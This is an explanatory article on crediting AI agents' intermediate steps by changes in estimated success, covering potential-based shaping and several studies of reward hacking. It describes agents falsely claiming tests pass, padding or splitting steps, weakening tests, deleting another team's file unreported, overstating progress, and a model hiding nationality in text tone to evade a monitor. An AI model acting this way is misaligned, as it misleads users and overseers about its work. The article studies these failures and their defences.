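Subgoals gave clear boundaries in OSWorld-Pro, where fewer than 2 percent of steps served more than one subgoal. Agents averaged about 5 to 21 steps to complete a subgoal, depending on the model. Open-ended research has no such list of subgoals, so the best available boundary may be where the agent changes what it is trying to find out.

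Anyone using a model judge also has to decide whether to start a new conversation at each boundary. A new conversation prevents the previous forecast from influencing the next one, but it may also make the errors in the two forecasts less alike, so less of the error cancels when the grader subtracts one from the other. Trying both options on runs with known results is a sensible way to choose.

The final report should give a range for each credit. Suppose five people forecast the coding agent's chances around the repair and the refactoring, with these invented results:

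| Grader | Before the repair | After the repair | After the refactoring | Credit for repair | Credit for refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.65 | +0.35 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.30 | −0.05 |

The graders' forecasts before the repair differ by as much as 0.30, but their credits for the repair differ by only 0.10, because a grader who is optimistic before the repair tends to be optimistic after it too. The report could give the repair +0.35, with a range of +0.30 to +0.40. The refactoring has a middle value of −0.05 and a range of −0.10 to +0.05, so the graders don't agree on whether it did any harm. Each grader should subtract their own earlier forecast from their own later one, because subtracting one grader's forecast from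 another's could give the repair anything from +0.10 to +0.60.

The range covers only disagreement. If all five graders overlooked the same bug, their credits could be close together and still wrong.

People can't grade many runs this carefully. In OSWorld-Pro, an annotator needed 5 to 20 hours to label every step of one task, though forecasting at about ten boundaries would take less time. A model judge graded all 305 tasks for about $250, and a developer could check such a judge against a small sample graded by people.

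As with reruns, an automatic estimate of V could help people decide where to look. A developer might run an estimator over 1,000 records and send graders the segments where V changed most, along with some chosen at random to include cases the estimator may have missed. The graders should not see the estimates until they have finished. A note that V fell by 0.30 in a segment would be much like the expert's note in Brown and colleagues' experiment, and the graders might find a fault simply because they expected one.

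## Can a segment raise the estimate without improving the outcome?

An agent can raise V just by writing something, even if its work is no better, because the estimator's input often includes the agent's own plans, summaries and statements about what it has finished. Baseball players, by contrast, can change their team's estimated chance of winning only by playing. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's written reasoning can lead model judges to count failed tasks as successes.

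V is easiest to inflate when it comes from the agent's stated confidence, but a model judge that reads the transcript can also be misled. Rerunning the task is safer, although the agent that continues also reads the transcript. If the transcript contains a false claim that the tests pass, that agent may not run them again, so the claim could lower the true chance of success while raising a judge's estimate of it.

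### Moving credit between segments

Suppose the coding agent ends segment 3, the repair, by writing that all the tests pass, although it hasn't run them. The estimator puts V at 0.95 instead of 0.80. The record of segment 4 then shows that the agent never ran the tests, and V falls to 0.75, the same value as in the original example.

| Segment | V at end, no claim | Credit | V at end, with claim | Credit |
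|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduces the bug | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| 2. Writes a test that exposes a second bug | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| 3. Fixes both bugs | 0.80 | +0.35 | 0.95 | +0.50 |
| 4. Refactors code | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| 5. Submits, and passes | 1.00 | +0.25 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| Whole task | | +0.60 | | +0.60 |

The claim moves 0.15 of credit from the refactoring to the repair. The total is still +0.60, but the refactoring now appears to have done four times as much harm as before. If a subagent had made the repair, it would have gained the credit that the main agent lost.

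If nothing in segment 4 exposes the claim, the estimate stays 0.15 too high until the result arrives. V is 0.90 before the submission instead of 0.75, so the submission earns +0.10 instead of +0.25 if it passes and loses 0.90 instead of 0.75 if it fails. In each case, a later segment's score is lower by exactly what the claim added, as long as a true result replaces the last estimate.

Many tasks never get a true result. For example, nobody may ever check whether a research summary is right. If the coding run stopped after segment 4 and nobody ran the tests, the last estimate would have to be used as the result. The total credit would be 0.90 − 0.40 = +0.50 with the claim and 0.75 − 0.40 = +0.35 without it. The claim would add 0.15 to the agent's credit, and no later segment would remove it.

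### Picking the best segments also picks the errors

A developer may want to collect the segments with the highest credits, perhaps to use in training as examples of good work. Some of those segments rank highly because they were good, and others because errors in the estimates raised their credit.

Suppose the true credits of many segments average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose also that the error in each credit has a standard deviation of 0.071, which is what two unrelated errors of 0.05 produce. If both follow a bell curve, then

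average true credit = measured credit × 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.071²)

On average, about two thirds of the measured gain is real, so segments that measure +0.30 are worth about +0.20 and the other 0.10 is error. The errors average out across all the segments, but not across the ones the developer picked.

Unsupported claims make this worse. Suppose 500 of 10,000 segments contain an unsupported claim that adds 0.15 to their credit. About 55 of them would receive credit above +0.30, compared with about 68 of the other 9,500. Segments with these claims would therefore be 5 percent of the total but about 45 percent of those above +0.30. Scoring the chosen segments again with a second estimator would reveal much of the random error, but that estimator might also give extra credit for the same claims.

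### Rewards for extra steps

Training repeats this selection many times and changes the model as it goes, so the model produces more of whatever scored well. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without accomplishing what its developers wanted the score to measure. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with small models and math problems, which used scores for individual steps instead of changes in V.

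In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve competition problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points. A process reward model also gave each step a score of up to 1, and training added these scores together.

The model learned to write extra steps that did nothing. In one solution, which earned 146 points in total, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. These low scores were correct, but they were all positive, so each empty step still added to the total. At 0.15 each, 34 empty steps earn more than a correct answer.

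| Reward used in training | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.6% |
| Final answer plus summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Final answer plus step scores, with Clip | 30.3% |
| Final answer plus step scores, with Delta | 30.7% |
| Final answer plus step scores, with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2 percent comes from the first of five passes through the training data, and accuracy fell further after that. A true check on the model's final answer throughout training didn't help, because the training added up the scores themselves. If it had added up the changes in the score, the intermediate scores would have canceled out, and the model couldn't have accumulated reward by adding steps.

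Gao and colleagues tried two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 ends up with 0 and an empty step that scores 0.15 ends up with −0.75, so padding a solution with empty steps lowers its total score.

Delta gives most steps their own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step earns only the reward for the final answer. If the first three of four steps score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, they earn 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, which add up to 0.90. Inserting an empty step that scores 0.15 before the third one changes the rewards to 0.10, 0.65, −0.55 and 0.70, but the total stays at 0.90.

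Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, the reverse of the subtraction in the baseball credits. A step's reward is therefore negative if the next step scores higher. As with the baseball credits, the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up. The rewards from any step to the end equal that step's own score plus the reward for the answer, so the model gains nothing by adding steps afterwards.

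Both remedies prevented the collapse, but even together they beat training on final answers alone by less than one percentage point. Simpler remedies were less reliable. For example, a fixed penalty for each step could still let a padded solution score higher than a correct one.

### Thinking without solving

Summed scores can also teach a model to avoid the hard part of a problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that began its solutions with a few steps of general thinking. Those steps scored well because they had no errors, while the calculation steps sometimes had errors and lost points. Training made the thinking steps more likely and the calculation steps less likely, until the model wrote only the thinking and never solved the problem.

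Training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model averaged about 30 percent on five sets of mathematics problems, down from 39.5 percent before training. A version that also checked the final answers to a tenth of the problems collapsed at the same point.

Cheng and colleagues then valued each solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum, so adding a step couldn't raise the solution's value. With this change, the model averaged 49.3 percent when trained on step scores alone, compared with 48.3 percent when trained on checked answers alone.

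By update 270, the model was exploiting a remaining weakness in the scorer by answering problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer graded each step without information about whether more would follow, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error, so the step scores rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. Checking the final answers to 10 percent of the problems prevented this during the main experiment and gave the best average, 53.3 percent.

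### Changing what counts as a step

In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, December 2025), the model marked the start and end of each step itself. One version of the reward gave 60 percent of the weight to the scorer's overall verdict and 40 percent to the share of steps it judged correct.

The model learned to split easy steps. If one of four steps is wrong, 75 percent are correct. Splitting each of the three correct steps in two makes six of seven correct, or 86 percent, without fixing the mistake. One problem took 19 steps early in training and 39 later, because the model spread simple additions over several lines.

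When another version divided each step's score by the number of steps, the model put the whole solution into a single step, which could earn the full score alone.

A third fault resembles the coding agent's unsupported claim. When Rahman and colleagues placed no limits on the format, the model attempted the problem and then added a different problem that it could solve. The scorer judged the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. They stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it. With that rule and a reward based only on the scorer's verdict, their best model averaged 47.4 percent on six sets of problems, compared with 43.9 percent for a model trained on known answers. So a flawed scorer can still be useful if developers find its weaknesses and block them.

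When the credits are changes in V, splitting or merging segments doesn't change the total, but it does change the average per segment. The five segments of the coding task average +0.12 each. If the agent could present the same work as one segment, its average would be +0.60. Counting the segments with positive credit would instead encourage the agent to split its good work into many pieces. The grader should therefore choose the boundaries.

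### Agents that mistake activity for progress

An agent can report progress that hasn't happened even if nobody has trained it to do so. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, asked an agent to improve a website so that more people would sign up. The agent made one change in each of six rounds. A simulation then counted how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors signed up, based on features such as page size and the number of sign-up steps. The agent couldn't see or reach the simulation.

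The researchers compared three methods of deciding whether to keep a change. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second used a stronger model that read the files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts, but not the sign-up count. The third kept a change only if the count rose. They ran each method three times, starting from an average of 33 sign-ups.

| Basis for keeping a change | Kept changes that did not raise sign-ups | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
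|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model as judge | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups did not rise in 56 percent of them. The zero in the last row follows from the rule for keeping changes, so it is not a finding. The judge kept 40 percent of the changes that did not raise sign-ups and rejected 37.5 percent of those that did. In one case it approved a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean change, and sign-ups fell by 23.

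In one run, the agent's six changes altered the count by +14, +48, +9, −6, −1 and −6. An estimator that trusted the agent's reports would have given positive credit to all six. The early changes worked because they removed obvious obstacles. Later changes, such as adding testimonials, sounded just as sensible but made the page worse.

Park and Choi also gave the agent a task with five requirements that anyone could check by reading the files, such as a sign-up process with exactly three steps. The same judge made no mistakes on this task, but half of the changes kept because the agent said they helped still brought no improvement. The judge had failed on the first task because the files didn't show how visitors would respond. Since the researchers chose how their simulated visitors responded and ran each version only three times, the exact percentages could be quite different on a real website.

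### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to base V on facts that the agent's words can't change, such as the output of tests that the grader's own system ran. In the coding example, V would stay at 0.80 after the repair. But an estimator that ignores everything the agent writes would miss useful work, such as a clear plan or a note about an unusual setting. It may be better to let the estimator read the agent's text but require evidence from the environment before a claim can raise V.

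A separate evaluator also helps. In Park and Choi's experiment, the judge kept far fewer unhelpful changes than would have been kept based on the agent's own reports. But the agent's account of its work may sway an evaluator that reads it, as the false expert notes swayed the judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment. The evaluator can also withhold its scores from the agent. When the agent learned only whether each change had been kept, the final count averaged 110, about the same as the 113 it reached when it saw the scores.

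Developers can freeze the estimator while the agent trains, which keeps the estimates before and after a segment on the same scale. If an update raised all the estimates by 0.05 in the middle of a segment, that segment's score would rise by 0.05 regardless of what the agent did. But a frozen estimator also keeps its weaknesses, and the agent can learn to exploit them, as happened in the mathematics experiments. Cheng and colleagues suggest updating the scorer as the model learns, as do Rahman and colleagues. A reasonable compromise is to keep the estimator fixed during each round of training, then retrain it on failed attempts that it had rated highly.

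The strongest of the four defences is a sound final check, because it limits how much inflated estimates can affect the total. The theorem on potential-based shaping, explained in the next section, gives a similar guarantee about the best behaviour under stated conditions. A final check doesn't correct the credits of individual segments, though, so a grader still needs the other defences.

A check can also accept a correct answer without detecting problems in the text around it. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in another experiment, the model began to give correct answers inside long, repetitive text. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then gave no reward to highly repetitive answers, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their measure of repetition didn't detect.

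### Final checks that agents can game

Agents sometimes cheat on the final check itself. The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Vaid (2026) told agents that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, and 33 percent of them cheated in the first round (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*). Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

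The rates vary enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, lists how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are five of the results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
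| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which adds that the seven lowest rates all belong to models from those two companies. Gray Swan also counts behaviours other than tampering with the scorer as cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A check that measured only the free space would have passed this run.

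When an agent cheats this way, the credits no longer reliably measure progress on the user's task. Suppose the coding agent weakens the tests in segment 4 so that almost any code will pass, and V rises from 0.80 to 0.99. The segment earns +0.19, the submission earns +0.01, and no later segment loses anything. The 0.99 is an accurate forecast of whether the work will pass, even though the user's program may still be broken. Rerunning the task from that point would confirm the forecast, because the continuations would face the same weakened tests.

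Developers can make this harder by keeping a second set of tests where the agent can't read or edit them. They should also inspect some passing runs, including those with large rises in V that the visible work doesn't explain.

Even a check that the agent can't reach may measure the wrong thing. In Park and Choi's experiment, removing the email verification step raised the number of sign-ups, so the simulation counted it as an improvement. The judge model had rejected such a change because it would only add unverified sign-ups.

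## What do agents learn when the credits become rewards?

To train an agent on its credits, a developer has to combine them with the reward for the final result. A theorem from 1999 shows how to do this without changing which behaviour is best, however poor the estimates are.

### Adding differences without changing the goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to earn as much total reward as it can. Its policy is the rule it follows for choosing actions. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. Let s be the state of the task before an action and s′ the state after it, and let Φ be a potential, a function that gives every state a number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that developers can add

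γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step without changing which policy is best.

Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to sₙ. With discounting, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and last states cancel, as they do in the telescoping sum for baseball. If the potential is zero whenever an attempt ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. A policy's return is its average total discounted reward. From a given start, every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the policy that had the highest return before still has the highest.

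The credits in the coding example already have this form, with γ = 1, V as the potential and a reward of 1 for a pass. Just before the submission, V is 0.75. The potential then drops to zero, which subtracts 0.75, and the pass adds 1, so the submission's total reward is +0.25, the same as its credit.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate. The alternative estimator for the coding task gave the needless refactoring +0.20 and the submission +0.10. If the agent had skipped the refactoring and still passed, the submission would have raised V from 0.70 to 1 and received +0.30. The agent gets 0.30 either way, so it has no reason to refactor.

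That protection works only if training passes later rewards back to earlier segments. If the agent learned from each segment's credit alone, the refactoring would earn 0.20 and the smaller reward for the submission would not count against it, so the agent would learn to refactor. Exact estimates would prevent this, because only actions better than the agent's usual choice would earn positive credit on average.

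The theorem also requires a fixed potential, so that the value at the end of one segment is the value at the start of the next. The potential must be zero at every ending, including when the agent runs out of time. Suppose it instead stayed at the last estimate when time ran out. In the coding example, a false claim that the tests pass raises V from 0.80 to 0.95. The agent would then earn 0.95 − 0.40 = +0.55 by stalling until time runs out, but only 0.80 − 0.40 = +0.40 on average by submitting.

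If the credits leave out γ, equal rises and falls also no longer cancel when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a rise of 0.20 followed one step later by a fall of 0.20 would give a net discounted reward of 0.20 − 0.18 = +0.02.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Unless the developer knows more about the task, any change without this form, other than rescaling the original reward, can give a worse policy the highest reward. Changes that do have this form preserve whatever the original reward favoured, so if the agent can pass by weakening the tests, doing so remains just as rewarding.

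### Breaking a test and repairing it

Suppose V is 0.80 after the coding agent's repair. The agent then breaks a working test, which lowers V to 0.60, and restores it, which raises V back to 0.80. The two credits are −0.20 and +0.20, so breaking and restoring the test earns nothing overall. If the developer rewards only increases in V, each repetition earns +0.20, and five repetitions earn as much as the reward for passing.

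The table adds five such loops to the coding run, with each loop counted as two segments.

| Reward rule | Original run | With five loops |
|---|---|---|
| All changes count | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Only rises count | +0.75 | +1.75 |
| Average per segment, work passes | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Average per segment, work fails | −0.08 | −0.03 |

Averaging the credits discourages loops when the agent is likely to pass but encourages them when it is likely to fail, because looping spreads the loss over more segments.

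In a well-known case from 1998, researchers gave an agent extra reward for riding a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly. Ng and colleagues trace some faults of this kind to extra rewards that are not differences in a potential.

Rewarding only rises in V also encourages gambling. If V is p before a submission, the submission earns 1 − p with probability p and loses nothing when it fails, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. That is 0.25 when p is 0.50 but only 0.03 when p is 0.97. An agent that tested its work thoroughly before submitting would therefore earn less for the submission than one that left the result in doubt.

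Capping the size of each reward and penalty can steady training, but it leaves a different loophole. With a cap of 0.10, an agent that breaks the test in one segment loses 0.10 instead of 0.20. If it then repairs the test over two segments, it gains 0.10 in each, for a net gain of 0.10 from the loop.

The effect of a bonus at the end of the task depends on what it rewards. An extra 0.50 for passing is harmless, because the agent most likely to pass still receives the most reward. An extra 0.10 for finishing within five segments would lead the agent to skip a sixth segment that raised its chance of passing by 0.05. A bonus equal to a quarter of the last estimate would reward the agent for false claims that nobody had exposed by then.

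### A shot that hurts the shooter's average

Basketball players have faced a similar problem with averages. When a quarter is about to end, a player far from the basket can attempt a long shot, called a heave, or hold the ball until time runs out. According to Fox Sports' *NBA 'Heave Rule' Allows Deep End-of-Quarter Shots Without Hurting Percentages*, many players avoided heaves to protect their shooting percentages. CBS Sports adds that some players' contracts reward a high percentage.

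Players made about 4 percent of such shots in the season before the rule changed, the Lethbridge Herald (2025) reports. If a player has made 8 of 16 shots, a missed heave lowers the player's shooting percentage from 50 to 47.1, while holding the ball leaves it unchanged.

WPA would have rewarded the attempt. Suppose two evenly matched teams are tied at the end of the third quarter. By Stern's formula, again with a standard deviation of 15 points, a three-point lead at that moment gives a 65.5 percent chance of winning. A successful heave adds 0.155, so an attempt with a 4 percent chance of going in adds about 0.006 on average. If time runs out during the shot, a miss leaves the game tied, and the player would get the same credit as one who held the ball.

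In 2025 the NBA, the main North American basketball league, began counting some of these shots as attempts by the team but not by the player. The rule covers shots from at least 36 feet in the last three seconds of the first three quarters, on plays that start in the team's own half. This removes the penalty in those cases, but a miss from 30 feet at the buzzer still lowers the player's percentage.

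An agent rewarded for its average credit per segment would have a reason to avoid useful work that earns less than that average. If five segments earn an average of 0.12, an extra check that adds 0.05 to the chance of success lowers the average to about 0.11. Rewarding the total credit would encourage the agent to run the check.

### TRACE: crediting a search by how predictable the answer becomes

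In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied the subtraction to agents that answer difficult questions by searching through documents. They know the right answer to every training question, so they measure how predictable that answer is from the record so far, without a trained estimator or reruns.

After every tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the record. It calculates the average log-probability of the words in the right answer, a number that would be zero if the model were certain of them. The gap d is the distance from zero, plus 0.1. The value of the record after k tool calls is

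V = log(d₀ / dₖ)

where d₀ is the gap at the start. This V is not a probability and can exceed 1. The credit for a turn, meaning one tool call and its result, is the change in V, which equals the logarithm of the old gap divided by the new one. Halving the gap always earns log 2, or 0.69, whether the gap shrinks from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. These credits telescope, so a search that adds nothing earns nothing.

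But a search may only return a list of links, and the answer becomes more predictable when the agent opens one of them. Tao and colleagues therefore give each turn a weighted average of its own credit and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Here is an invented example:

| Turn | Gap afterwards | Own credit | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0 | | |
| 1. Searches and gets a list of links | 4.0 | 0 | +0.41 |
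| 2. Opens a page with a strong clue | 2.0 | +0.69 | +0.51 |
| 3. Finds a passage that confirms it | 1.0 | +0.69 | +0.39 |
| 4. Repeats the first search | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | +1.39 | +1.31 |

The search now gets credit for the page it led to, but the sum of the credits no longer depends only on the first and last values. If the agent added a useless search before turn 1, the plain credits would still total 1.39. With look-ahead, that search would earn 0.18 because the clue falls within its window. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they give up exact telescoping to reward delayed effects.

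The damage is limited because the turn credits have a weight of only 0.2, compared with 1 for the final-answer reward. The last three turns also get an extra share of that final reward. Even without look-ahead, the theorem wouldn't cover this method, because it trains each turn on that turn's own credit and leaves out the credits of later turns.

The table compares TRACE with GRPO, which uses only the final result. The scores are percentages on four tests of search agents.

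| Test | 4B model, GRPO | 4B model, TRACE | 30B model, GRPO | 30B model, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 30.0 | 35.6 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| BrowseComp | 5.1 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 12.9 |
| GAIA | 38.8 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 52.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 44.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 45.0 |
| Average | 29.5 | 34.0 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 13.4 and the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 16.7, so most of the improvement came from the final reward. TRACE also learned faster. By update 160, the larger model trained with TRACE had passed the score that the baseline reached on BrowseComp-Plus at update 200.

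Tao and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time, using the smaller model and BrowseComp-Plus. Crediting the plain change in log-probability scored 32.4, while crediting the change in the logarithm of the gap scored 35.5. Two moderate look-ahead settings scored 34.7 and 35.6, but the longest scored 28.9, slightly below GRPO. Weighting the turn credits too heavily lowered the score to 31.1. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

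The method suits questions with short, known answers. It is less well suited to code repair, where many different fixes can be correct and a model may assign a low probability to one of them even when the agent is close to another. The credits can also mislead on search tasks, since a page that happens to mention the right name may make the answer more predictable without giving the agent any reason to choose it.

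### TEV: paying for unfinished work

In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) deliberately change the objective. They built 1,170 long computer tasks, such as turning six months of messy retail data into a clean database. A program generates the correct data and then damages a copy for the agent to repair, so the researchers know what the files should contain at each stage.

After every turn, a scorer compares the agent's files with the correct ones and gives a progress value Φ between 0 and 1. Each stage has a weight, and it can't score higher than the stages it depends on, so a correct total calculated from a wrong table earns nothing. Φ also falls if the agent spoils finished work. The reward for each turn is the change in Φ, multiplied by 0.25. A pass earns a further 1, so the whole attempt earns

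1 if it passes + 0.25 × final Φ

The theorem would require the potential to drop to zero at the end, which would cancel all the progress rewards. Hu and colleagues keep the final potential because their training method, like GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. If all the attempts fail and earn the same total, the agent learns nothing from the comparison. For an agent that passes 5 percent of the time, 66 percent of groups of eight attempts fail completely. In one test, 192 attempts at the database task all earned zero from the final check, but progress varied within every group of eight.

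A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so no single failure can outscore a success. But averages can favour a less successful agent. Suppose agent A passes 10 percent of the time and its failures are almost complete, while agent B passes 25 percent of the time and its failures achieve nothing. Their average rewards are

A: 0.10 × 1.25 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.35

B: 0.25 × 1.25 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.31

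Training would favor A. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen only when the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. They measure success only by the final check, which would reveal such a shift.

The agent can't raise Φ through what it says about its work, because the scorer reads only its files. The researchers also tried 14 ways of cheating on each task, including submitting empty output and copying the input, and accepted the task only if all of them scored zero.

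The researchers compared several rewards on the same training tasks, using a 9-billion-parameter model. They tested it on 18 difficult computing and mathematics problems, with five attempts at each.

| Reward | Average score | Average best score of five | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Final check only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Level of Φ after each turn, plus final check | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 |
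| Change in Φ after each turn, plus final check | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 |

Progress rewards helped, but it is uncertain whether rewarding changes in the estimated chance of success works better than rewarding its level. The average scores are equal, and the last column differs by one problem. Most of the gain in the best score of five also disappeared when the researchers stopped comparing each turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts.

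Their clearest objection to rewarding the level of Φ is that an agent collects the reward again every turn it stays at a high level, which gives it a reason to prolong the task. Agents rewarded this way more often ran out of space for text before submitting. The mathematics models that padded their solutions to collect step scores had a similar incentive.

### Asking whether each step helped

In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities, without further training for these tasks. After each attempt, the model reads the whole record, including whether the attempt succeeded, and estimates the probability that each step made progress. Because each step gets its own estimate of progress, the method doesn't subtract one estimate of success from another.

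These answers are direct ratings made with knowledge of the outcome. From each step's rating, the researchers subtract the average rating across eight attempts at the same task, then divide by the spread and add the result to the training method's existing reward signal. Each rating affects only the training of its own step, so this is not potential-based shaping, and Fan and colleagues note that it can change what the agent finally learns.

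In WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases had an average rating of 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 for all steps. Each rating was reasonable, but comparing ratings across different kinds of steps taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches fixed this.

With that correction in WebShop, the ratings considerably improved a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also helped when added to GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same position.

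| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with step ratings | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with step ratings | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |

In ALFWorld, GRPO with ratings reached 80 percent success after 70 updates. GiGPO took 120 updates, and plain GRPO did not reach 80 percent within 150. The ratings cost less than $20 per training run.

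Fan and colleagues also tried a simple rule that gave a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step, and 1 otherwise. The agent learned to look around and check what it was carrying, which earned 1s but didn't help with the task. After 60 updates it succeeded in 11 percent of familiar rooms, compared with 37 percent for plain GRPO and 72 percent with the model's ratings.

### Faster learning and correct credits

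These experiments show that extra rewards can help an agent learn sooner, and sometimes learn more. The experiments are much weaker evidence that the credit for any particular segment is right.

In TEV, agents had the same average score whether they were rewarded for the level of Φ or for changes in it. The two rewards can't both correctly measure what a turn contributed. When the agent does nothing and Φ stays at 0.80, rewarding levels credits the turn with 0.80 of progress, while rewarding changes credits it with none. Training averages over thousands of attempts, so credits can guide it well even if many of them are wrong.

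The theorem supports the same conclusion. A developer can choose a potential because it leads the agent towards useful states early on, even if it doesn't equal the chance of success. TEV's Φ measures how much correct work is in the files. Finishing a stage worth 0.20 of the total may hardly change the agent's chance of passing if the stage is very easy.

The simple rule made the agent worse than plain GRPO, so not just any step reward would help, and the model's ratings probably contained real information about which steps were useful. Fan and colleagues also checked this more directly. They chose their WebShop question using scripted attempts in which they knew which steps were right, and found that the question separated right from wrong steps of the same kind better than their first version did. In ALFWorld, actions that had no effect got the same ratings in successful and failed attempts,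 so the ratings did not simply repeat the outcome.

Another useful control would be to shuffle the credits among the segments of each attempt and train again. If the agent learned just as fast, the improvement wouldn't depend on which segment got which credit.

### MONA: keeping later rewards out of earlier steps

Passing later rewards back to earlier steps makes errors in the potential harmless, but it also teaches the agent to prepare for those rewards in ways nobody intended. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking when it takes the agent at least two steps. To prevent it, the paper proposes training each step only on its own immediate reward plus an approval score. An overseer sets the score by judging how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it led to.

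Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise

reward at step i + all later rewards

while MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) maximises

reward at step i + approval at step i

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful. In the coding example, an overseer would approve of writing the test because it was a sensible choice, and would approve just as much after the test exposed a bug. Approval is therefore closer to Q − V, the credit for the choice, than to the change in V over the whole segment.

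In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests it had never seen. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code, although both methods used the same scores. Farquhar and colleagues repeated each method ten times. The setting is rather artificial because they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

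In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the correct decision and used a monitor to penalise any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise, but when the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's accuracy fell sharply. With MONA, the change made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

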